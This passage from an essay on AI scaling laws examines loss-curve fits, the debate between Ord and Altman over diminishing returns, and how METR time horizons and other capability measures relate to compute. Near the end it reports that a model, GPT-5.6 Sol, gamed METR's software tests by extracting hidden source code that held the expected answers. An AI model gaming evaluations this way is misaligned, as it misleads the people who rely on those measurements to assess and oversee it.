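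|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.155 | 88 times | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 points | 1.817 | 0.178 | 49 times | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 points | 1.89 | 0.196 | 35 times | 2.01 | 1.94 |

Fits with a higher floor have a larger κ. All three curves describe much the same measurements, so if less of the loss is reducible, that part has to shrink faster. The figure of 49 therefore applies only with a floor of 1.82. Restoring five excluded runs raises the floor by 0.07 nats, nearly half of Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

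The refit's standard errors are 0.03 for the floor and 0.02 for each exponent. If both exponents were off by one standard error in the same direction, the multiple for a halving would be about 40 or about 62, depending on the direction. The multiple is therefore too uncertain to quote to two digits.

The floor is the hardest constant to pin down, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), because estimating it requires the most expensive runs, which combine a large model, a lot of data and long training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations, ahead of the fitting procedure.

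Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 Chinchilla paper allowed three readings of each model's parameter count, which differed by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit under each reading, and none of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Shifting every model's count by up to 40 million in either direction moved the floor between 1.565 and 1.897 and the parameter exponent between 0.199 and 0.481. They describe the change in the floor as gentle, at about 21%, but it is about twice the reducible loss of 0.157 nats. The distortion was extreme, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters, but real studies do count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out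 embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

That choice helps explain why the two groups published such different exponents for compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares Kaplan's 0.057 with the 0.155 to 0.178 that follows from the later fits. It uses the Chinchilla law to simulate results for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues used, leaves out the embedding compute and fits a curve with no floor. The exponent roughly matches Kaplan's. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore seems to come from model size and how compute was counted, and the models themselves may have behaved similarly.

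Changing the formula can matter more than changing the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the reconstructed points with separate terms for model width and depth, and gets a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, close to the refit's 0.366. *Practical Scaling Laws* fits the Chinchilla data with two data terms instead of one, with exponents of 0.182 and 1.295. With the model size fixed and enough data, the term with the smaller exponent dominates, and halving it takes about 45 times the data, compared with 6.7 times for the refit's single data term. Neither analysis adds new training runs, so the measurements alone don't show which formula to extrapolate.

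*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) demonstrates the same problem on artificial data whose true curve is known. The curve's exponent changes from about 0.47 to about 0.33 partway along, yet several different scaling laws fit it almost equally well. The researchers designed the example to have this property, so it shows that the ambiguity can occur, but not how often.

Some experimental designs make the constants even harder to separate. If a developer trains every model at 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the parameter and data terms merge into one when their exponents are nearly equal. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) calculates that, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the uncertainty in A is on the order of 17 times larger than the uncertainty in the merged coefficient. The developer can still predict the loss of a bigger model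 at the same ratio, but has little basis for predicting the loss at a different ratio.

The agreement between the refit and the other 2022 methods also calls for some caution. One of those methods fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in that procedure, though it doesn't quantify the errors in published studies. The remaining method, which takes the lowest loss at each level of compute directly from the training curves, also supports increasing parameters and data about equally. The advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data is better supported than estimates of exactly how much the inputs must grow for the next improvement.

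### Beyond the measured range

Frontier models now lie far outside the range of these experiments. The largest fixed budget Hoffmann and colleagues used was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Chinchilla used about 200 times that much. It outperformed Gopher, which supported their advice on how to divide a budget, but one comparison is weak evidence about the exact shape of the loss curve. The largest Llama 3 model used nearly 13,000 times that budget, with about 39 tokens per parameter. It also used 44 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their own laws to have broken down.

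Forethought puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. Extrapolating three years from GPT-4 at that rate gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, over 400,000 times the largest fixed budget.

At 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the refit predicts a total loss of 1.857 nats, of which 0.040 is reducible. The standard error of the floor is 0.03 nats, three-quarters of the reducible loss, so a forecaster could predict the total to within 2% and still have almost no idea how much reducible loss remained.

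## Two readings of the same law

People who accept the same fitted laws can still disagree about whether the next model is worth building. Some focus on how much compute each improvement takes and conclude that this kind of progress can't last. Others focus on how much the improvements could be worth and conclude that developers should keep paying for them.

### Returns too poor to last

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, a set of mathematics problems for elite high-school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with training compute and with inference compute. Ord begins his Forethought essay by pointing out that the compute axis is logarithmic, so the chart OpenAI presented as smooth improvement also showed steep diminishing returns.

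Ord compares this with brute-force search, in which a program tries every possible solution. A combination lock has 1,000 combinations with three dials and 10,000 with four, so each extra dial multiplies the work of trying them all by ten. Computer scientists usually take that pattern as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is wrong for it. Training a network resembles brute-force search only in how the work grows, since it doesn't involve trying every answer. That growth alone also isn't enough to determine whether the method is poor or the problem is hard.

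The same pattern appears across OpenAI's successive models. Ord estimates that training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, roughly 70 times more each time. Each model was visibly better than the last, but he argues that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. They would normally conclude that an approach that kept needing such increases wasn't scaling well.

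Ord also accounts for improvements in training methods. Besides the fourfold annual growth in training compute, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, has therefore grown about twelvefold a year. But Ord argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for every level of performance without changing how steeply it rises from one level to the next. Suppose one level takes 100 units of compute and the next takes 7,000. After a year of algorithmic progress, they take about 33 and 2,333, so the second still takes 70 times as much as the first.

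Ord's essay centres on the distinction between progress per year and progress per dollar. Progress per year has been impressive, largely because developers have quadrupled their compute every year. Ord admires that as a feat of logistics but counts it as a cost. Progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures. He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

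Neil Thompson and colleagues made a similar case in 2020, before ChatGPT, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They started from statistical theory, in which error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so cutting error k-fold takes at least k² times the data. If the model has to grow in step with the data, compute rises at least as k⁴. Halving the error then takes at least 16 times the compute, and cutting it tenfold takes at least 10,000 times. They found that progress in fields such as image recognition and translation had depended heavily on growing compute, and concluded that progress along those lines was quickly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

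Developers have since scaled much further than that conclusion might have suggested. Thompson and colleagues also said that continued progress would require much more efficient methods, and the threefold annual gains that Ord cites partly reflect such methods. The paper provides stronger evidence that costs rise steeply than it does about when developers will stop paying them.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects more to the belief that scale produces the gains than to the cost of scale. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast, citing small models that beat much larger ones. She had already made much of this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B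 outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and techniques such as instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and adds little to training compute.

She also offers a reason for the diminishing returns. Developers typically show a network every training example the same number of times and minimise its average error. Common patterns account for most of that average, so even small models learn them early, while rare patterns provide only a weak training signal. A much larger model makes most of its gains on the rare patterns. On this account, developers use enormous amounts of compute to learn a small fraction of the data inefficiently, and a different architecture might learn it with much less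 compute.

Hooker's comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about model size. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much training compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute, so a small model may outperform a larger one only because its developers divided their compute better between parameters and training tokens. Some small models also learn from text that larger models produced, a technique Hooker includes in her list, and those gains depend on someone having trained the larger model. Her examples do show that developers can waste much of their scale, and that the curve for one generation of methods does not reliably predict the results of the next.

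The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026, states the pessimistic case. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) says the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds that the approach is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel considers compute for the most advanced models too expensive and thinks further progress will depend more on better algorithms, compact models and letting systems reason for longer. The panel also found no sign yet of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

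Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so its agreement with her isn't independent support. The finding about returns also describes 2026, but companies build data centres for revenue they expect later. The panel doesn't predict stagnation, and it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarises the finding of Stanford's AI Index for 2026, a separate annual survey, as acceleration rather than a plateau. Under Ord's distinction, this finding and the panel's view can both be correct, because progress can speed up from year to year while each step takes more resources than the last.

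### Returns worth paying for

Sam Altman accepts the logarithmic relationship but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Three Observations*, he writes that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He also claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows faster than any exponential. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

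The argument depends on two curves, one from compute to intelligence and one from intelligence to value. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence, and every point multiplies value by m. Value is then a power of compute with exponent log₁₀ m. If m is 5, the exponent is 0.70 and value grows more slowly than compute. If m is 10, value grows in proportion to compute. If m is 20, the exponent is 1.30, and ten times the compute produces twenty times the value even though intelligence rises by only one point. If the curve from intelligence to value is super-exponential, m keeps rising. The table uses invented numbers for three such cases.

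| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if each step multiplies it by 20 | Value if the steps multiply it by 4, 8, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 400 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 8,000 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 160,000 | 16,384 |

In the last column, value per unit of compute falls for the first two steps, rises on the third and passes its starting level on the fourth. After a 100-fold increase in compute, it is down by two thirds, and an investor might reasonably withdraw just before returns improve. But an investor would see much the same early results in the project with m fixed at 5, where returns keep falling.

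Altman gives no measurements to show which column describes AI, but he does offer an example. He describes a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He asks the reader to imagine a million of these agents, and similar ones in every field of knowledge work. With such agents, value might jump because a system that falls just short of doing a job may save a worker some time, while a slightly better one can do the job, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. Super-exponential growth can't continue forever, because the economy that pays for the intelligence is finite, but Altman's conclusion about the near future doesn't depend on endless growth.

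Scaling could be worth paying for even without a super-exponential curve. Ord explains that the laws impressed people such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, because they saw that compute still had room to grow. A large company could still fund a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits might justify the cost. At the high end, Ord writes, AI might replace more than half of all human labour and bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take centuries.

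If the first system is worth far more than it cost, a developer can keep scaling profitably for many steps despite poor returns. Suppose that system is worth a thousand times its cost, but each tenfold increase in cost multiplies value by only 5, an unfavourable case. Value per dollar halves at every step, yet the ninth step still adds more value than it costs, and the tenth is the first to add less. By then the developer would be spending at least a billion times the original amount, so some physical limit would probably have stopped the scaling first.

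In their 2020 paper, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and their colleagues also argued that the loss curve could understate progress, because smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that when GPT-3 appeared a few months later, many people scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Two years later, Gwern judged that the case for scaling had held up well. That history suggests that benchmark gains per unit of compute can be a poor guide to how useful a model will be, though one success doesn't show that the next 100-fold increase will repeat it.

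Predictability makes scaling more attractive to investors. A developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a large model before spending most of the money. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI began by believing that deep learning improves predictably with scale, and decided to keep going because of the measured scaling laws. Hooker, who sees the same incentive, calls size the most "de-risked" way to find new gains, and notes that a bigger model fits quarterly planning and is less risky to propose than an untried technique. She regards this as a reason companies overuse scale, but an investor choosing between the two proposals may see it as a good reason to fund the bigger model.

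The predictions are less dependable than this suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says the promise of predictable performance at large scale has "proved difficult to keep", and cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, an investor would still have to guess the revenue.

Ord notes that if each model earns enough to pay for the next, the process can continue until something other than money stops it. That condition is hard to meet. At fourfold growth a year, a 70-fold increase in compute takes about three years. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of future training runs, cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.39 times as much compute each year, after inflation. After three years it would buy about 2.7 times as much, so 70 times the compute would cost about 26 times as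 much. A developer with no outside funding would need each generation of models to bring in 26 times its training cost, after all other expenses. Investors can cover the difference, but only while they expect later generations to earn it back.

Altman's remaining observation makes that condition both easier and harder to meet. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Falling prices enlarge the market, but they also give a developer little time to recover the cost of a model before competitors sell the same ability for a tenth of the price. Lower prices for existing ability don't by themselves make the next level cheap to reach.

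Another reason to keep spending on scaling while the returns look bad is that AI systems may eventually become good enough to find the algorithmic improvements that human researchers look for today. Ord describes scaling as a possible way to reach the bottom of an escalator, which the systems could then ride up for some distance by improving themselves. A developer who believed this would care less about the return on each model built before that point.

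### What both sides accept

The two arguments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Altman accepts logarithmic returns in his first observation, and Ord allows that financial returns might grow quickly even while measures of quality grow slowly. Ord adds that if financial returns grew faster than spending, each extra dollar would bring in more than the last, which would explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

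Evidence that returns diminish therefore can't settle whether scaling will last. Ord claims only that scaling is an extraordinarily inefficient way to make progress, not that it is about to stop. To conclude that the returns are too poor for scaling to last, one must also assume that the value of AI won't rise fast enough, that the inputs will run out, or both. Altman has to assume both that the value will rise fast enough and that the inputs won't run out.

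### Where they disagree

A 70-fold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 19% under the 2020 law, and the reducible loss by 53% under the refit of the 2022 law. Neither percentage measures how many more jobs the model can do. Ord measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, which makes progress look tiny. Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so he is free to make progress look large. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker finds that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent". If she is right, the loss curve alone supports neither Ord's pessimism nor Altman's optimism about what the next model will be able to do.

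They also disagree about whether the exponent is fixed. If each generation takes 70 times the compute of the last, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a one-time gain of about a quarter of a generation. Doubling the exponent would reduce the compute multiple for the same improvement from 70 to about 8.4, for that generation and every later one. Ord sees no sign that ordinary algorithmic progress does this, but he thinks a new learning method might, since people learn without reading the entire internet. Hooker expects the next large gain in efficiency to need a new architecture. She points out that scaling predictions made before 2012 probably failed once convolutional networks, a design suited to images, came into use. Dubach quotes Sutskever, an early enthusiast for scaling, as saying "we need to go back to the age of research".

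The AI100 panel expects progress to come increasingly from longer reasoning, which raises the question of whether the newer kinds of scaling need less additional compute for the same gain. Altman's logarithm covers the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it, and the o1 chart shows accuracy rising with the logarithm of both. Inference compute might have a better exponent than training compute, or it might have a similar one and be at an earlier point on its curve, where multiplying it is still affordable.

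How far the inputs can grow depends partly on engineering. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems has recently grown about 3.55-fold a year, and forecasts that this growth will slow. The AI100 panel thinks the limits already matter. Some are political. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Altman's argument that investment has no reason to stop addresses the demand for compute, but doesn't show that companies can obtain the electricity, chips and data to meet it.

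Logarithmic returns produce steady progress only while compute keeps multiplying at the same rate. If compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, a 70-fold increase would take about six years rather than three. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, and AI systems that did their own research might make up more. But researchers also use compute to find and test better algorithms, so slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

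## Whether a small fall in loss can be a large gain in ability

The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but people pay for answers, working software and other finished jobs, so ability has to be measured separately. Researchers use several measures, including the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, the odds of a correct answer, the length of the tasks it can finish, and indices that combine many tests. The same series of models can seem to improve in a straight line, an S-curve or an exponential, depending on the measure.

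### From loss to test scores

Loss and ability have one exact connection. A model with an average loss of L over a passage of n tokens assigns that passage a probability of e^(−nL), because the token probabilities multiply. Under the refit of the 2022 law, using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.088 nats per token. That makes a typical token 9% more probable, a typical ten-token passage 2.4 times as probable, and a typical hundred-token passage about 6,600 times as probable.

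Those multiples apply to one exact wording, though, and most questions have many acceptable answers. A model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting style and stock phrases, without getting better at predicting the few tokens that make an answer right or wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure how test scores change with compute.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on the MMLU-Pro test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each score to odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so 80% correct becomes odds of 4. They then related the natural logarithm of the odds to the logarithm of training compute, adjusting for developer and release period. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the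 odds by 2.2. At that rate, doubling the odds takes about 7.5 times the compute.

The table applies their slope to an imaginary model that starts at 10% correct. The last column shows how many questions in a row the model would have an even chance of getting right.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Correct answers | Gain in percentage points | Odds | Questions in a row at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
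| 1 | 10.0% | | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 19.7% | 9.7 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 35.0% | 15.4 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 54.3% | 19.3 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 72.4% | 18.1 | 2.62 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 85.2% | 12.9 | 5.77 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.7% | 7.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 |

The percentage follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The log-odds would rise in a straight line. The odds grow by the same factor at every step, so they would grow exponentially over time if compute did. The last tenfold increase in compute added only 7.5 percentage points, but it more than doubled the run of correct answers.

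Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Developers vary a lot in how well they use it. Even after the adjustments for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The best model in their last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best in their first, Llama 2 70B. At their estimated slope, this increase multiplies the odds by about 19. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period, which only doubles the odds.

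The frontier result rests on a comparison of two models, and the data end when reasoning models were still new. Still, it suggests that most of the leading developers' progress on this test came from using more compute. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress could slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 a team led by Jason Wei at Google collected examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and called them emergent. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, small models scored close to zero while larger ones did well. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored.

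Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will answer correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Accuracy per digit may have risen smoothly throughout, and a test that gave partial credit would have shown it.

The jump still matters to someone who needs every digit to be correct. But a developer who tracks accuracy per digit has a better chance of predicting it, and the jump doesn't show that the underlying learning sped up.

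### Long tasks magnify small errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to tasks with many steps. They assume that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The model then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

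H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, though a test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point.

Each further doubling of task length requires only about half the gain in accuracy of the one before. To have an even chance of finishing a 32-step task, a model needs 97.9% accuracy per step. It needs 98.9% for 64 steps and 99.5% for 128. On a chart of accuracy, progress would seem to be running out. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can give this impression while economic value keeps growing, since employers often pay people for their time and a model that can do longer tasks may be worth more.

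This argument doesn't make the improvement any cheaper. When mistakes are rare, −ln p is almost equal to the error rate per step, ε, so the length at 50% success is about 0.693/ε. Now suppose the error rate follows a power law in compute, ε = aC^(−α). Then

H ≈ (0.693/a) × C^α

Halving the error rate per step doubles the task length a model can handle, and takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. If step errors fell as slowly as reducible loss does in the refit, with an exponent α of 0.178, each doubling of task length, such as from 64 steps to 128, would take 49 times the compute. Because errors compound across steps, an improvement in the error rate that looks negligible can produce a gain in task length that looks large, but task length grows exponentially over time only if compute does too.

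Sinha and colleagues also tested models on long tasks. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

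To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long records better but were just as vulnerable to records full of errors. Models that had learned to reason before answering did not have this problem, so the assumption of constant accuracy may be reasonable for them, though it fails for the others.

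The researchers also asked several leading models of 2025 to add a whole list in one turn, and measured the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy is constant across steps, those lengths imply per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers is much simpler than real work. They also tested at most four sizes of any one model, too few to estimate an exponent for task length.

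### Ord's half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length on more realistic work. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

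Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. An agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

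This is the formula of Sinha and colleagues with minutes in place of steps. It also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes (METR measured 15) and a 99% horizon of under one minute. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be unreliable on short tasks.

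Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can change during a task. The rate falls if a parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about a thousandth of the 50% horizon. METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon well, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

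But the failure rate measured across many tasks can fall over time even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through any one task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. An agent would succeed on 47% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant across all tasks, it would succeed on 22% of two-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 44%, because almost all its successes at these lengths come from the easier kind of task.

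Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish this mixture from a failure rate that really falls. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because they show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on the same tasks. Zhao finds that the repeated attempts in METR's data don't show a falling rate for any model, and suggest a rising one for several leading models. The evidence for a rising rate weakens or disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people, and it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting.

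The value of k affects how much compute longer tasks require. If more compute halves the failure rate at every point in a task, the horizon becomes twice as long when k is 1, 3.2 times as long when k is 0.6 and 1.4 times as long when k is 2. With an exponent of 0.178 for the failure rate, doubling the horizon would take 49 times the compute when k is 1, about 10 times when k is 0.6 and about 2,400 times when k is 2.

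### What a doubling of task length has cost

METR's time horizons have grown far faster than the loss law would suggest. METR (2026) revised its tests in January and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Ord cites twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which is a 2.3-fold increase every four months.

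| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in effective compute per doubling | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.8 times | 0.52 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.4 times | 0.78 |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 2.3 times | 0.84 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 times | 1.14 |

If each doubling of the time horizon had required 49 times the effective compute, it would have taken about 19 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Effective compute would have grown about 1,400-fold in that time. With an exponent of 0.178, that growth would have raised the horizon from 4 minutes to 15 minutes.

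One reason for the gap is that loss averages over every token in a large body of text, while success at a programming task may depend on a few decisions. An agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. If it went from fixing none to fixing nine out of ten, its horizon would grow about tenfold, even if it made just as many mistakes per step. The loss law doesn't determine the exponent for making fewer mistakes or for fixing more of them.

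Developers have also added inputs that the twelvefold figure doesn't fully count. They now train models on tasks with answers that a program can check, and they let agents generate far more text before finishing. Ord, in the introductions to *The Scaling Series*, puts the growth in tokens generated per task at about 100,000-fold over seven years, which raises the cost of running agents. The figure of 2.3 therefore compares two trends that happened together, and a developer who trained a model with 2.3 times the compute but changed nothing else shouldn't expect its horizon to double.

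The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

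This explains less of the recent growth than one might expect, because the fastest growth came after models had left the easy stretch. By Lee's figures, the leading horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

If a model's value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can complete, needing less compute for each doubling of length changes the investment case. At one doubling every four months, length grows eightfold a year. That is slower than effective compute but faster than physical compute, which grows fourfold a year, so a model's value would rise faster than the physical compute used to train it. With an exponent of 0.178 and the same growth in effective compute, length would grow only about 1.6-fold a year, far slower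 than physical compute. METR's measurements can't establish whether a two-day task is worth twice as much as a one-day task.

### How reliable the longest horizons are

The evidence for rapid growth depends heavily on METR's measurements, and those of the longest time horizons are weak. Lee gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In the January revision, METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of at least 16 hours.

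Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The measured horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

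These problems make it hard to tell whether growth has sped up again in 2026, but the gap with the loss law remains. Stopping at GPT-5, which Lee lists at 3 hours in August 2025, avoids the longest horizons. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every five months or slightly more on average, and each doubling took about three times the effective compute. Even if GPT-5's true horizon were half as long, each doubling would have taken less than four times the effective compute.

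The tasks may limit the result more than the statistics do. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, while horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software. The trend in one field therefore doesn't show how long a task an agent can complete in another.

### An index without a natural unit

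The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining scores from many tests, jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. Effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year, so this is a gain of 13 to 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If both trends stay steady, the best score grows with the logarithm of effective compute.

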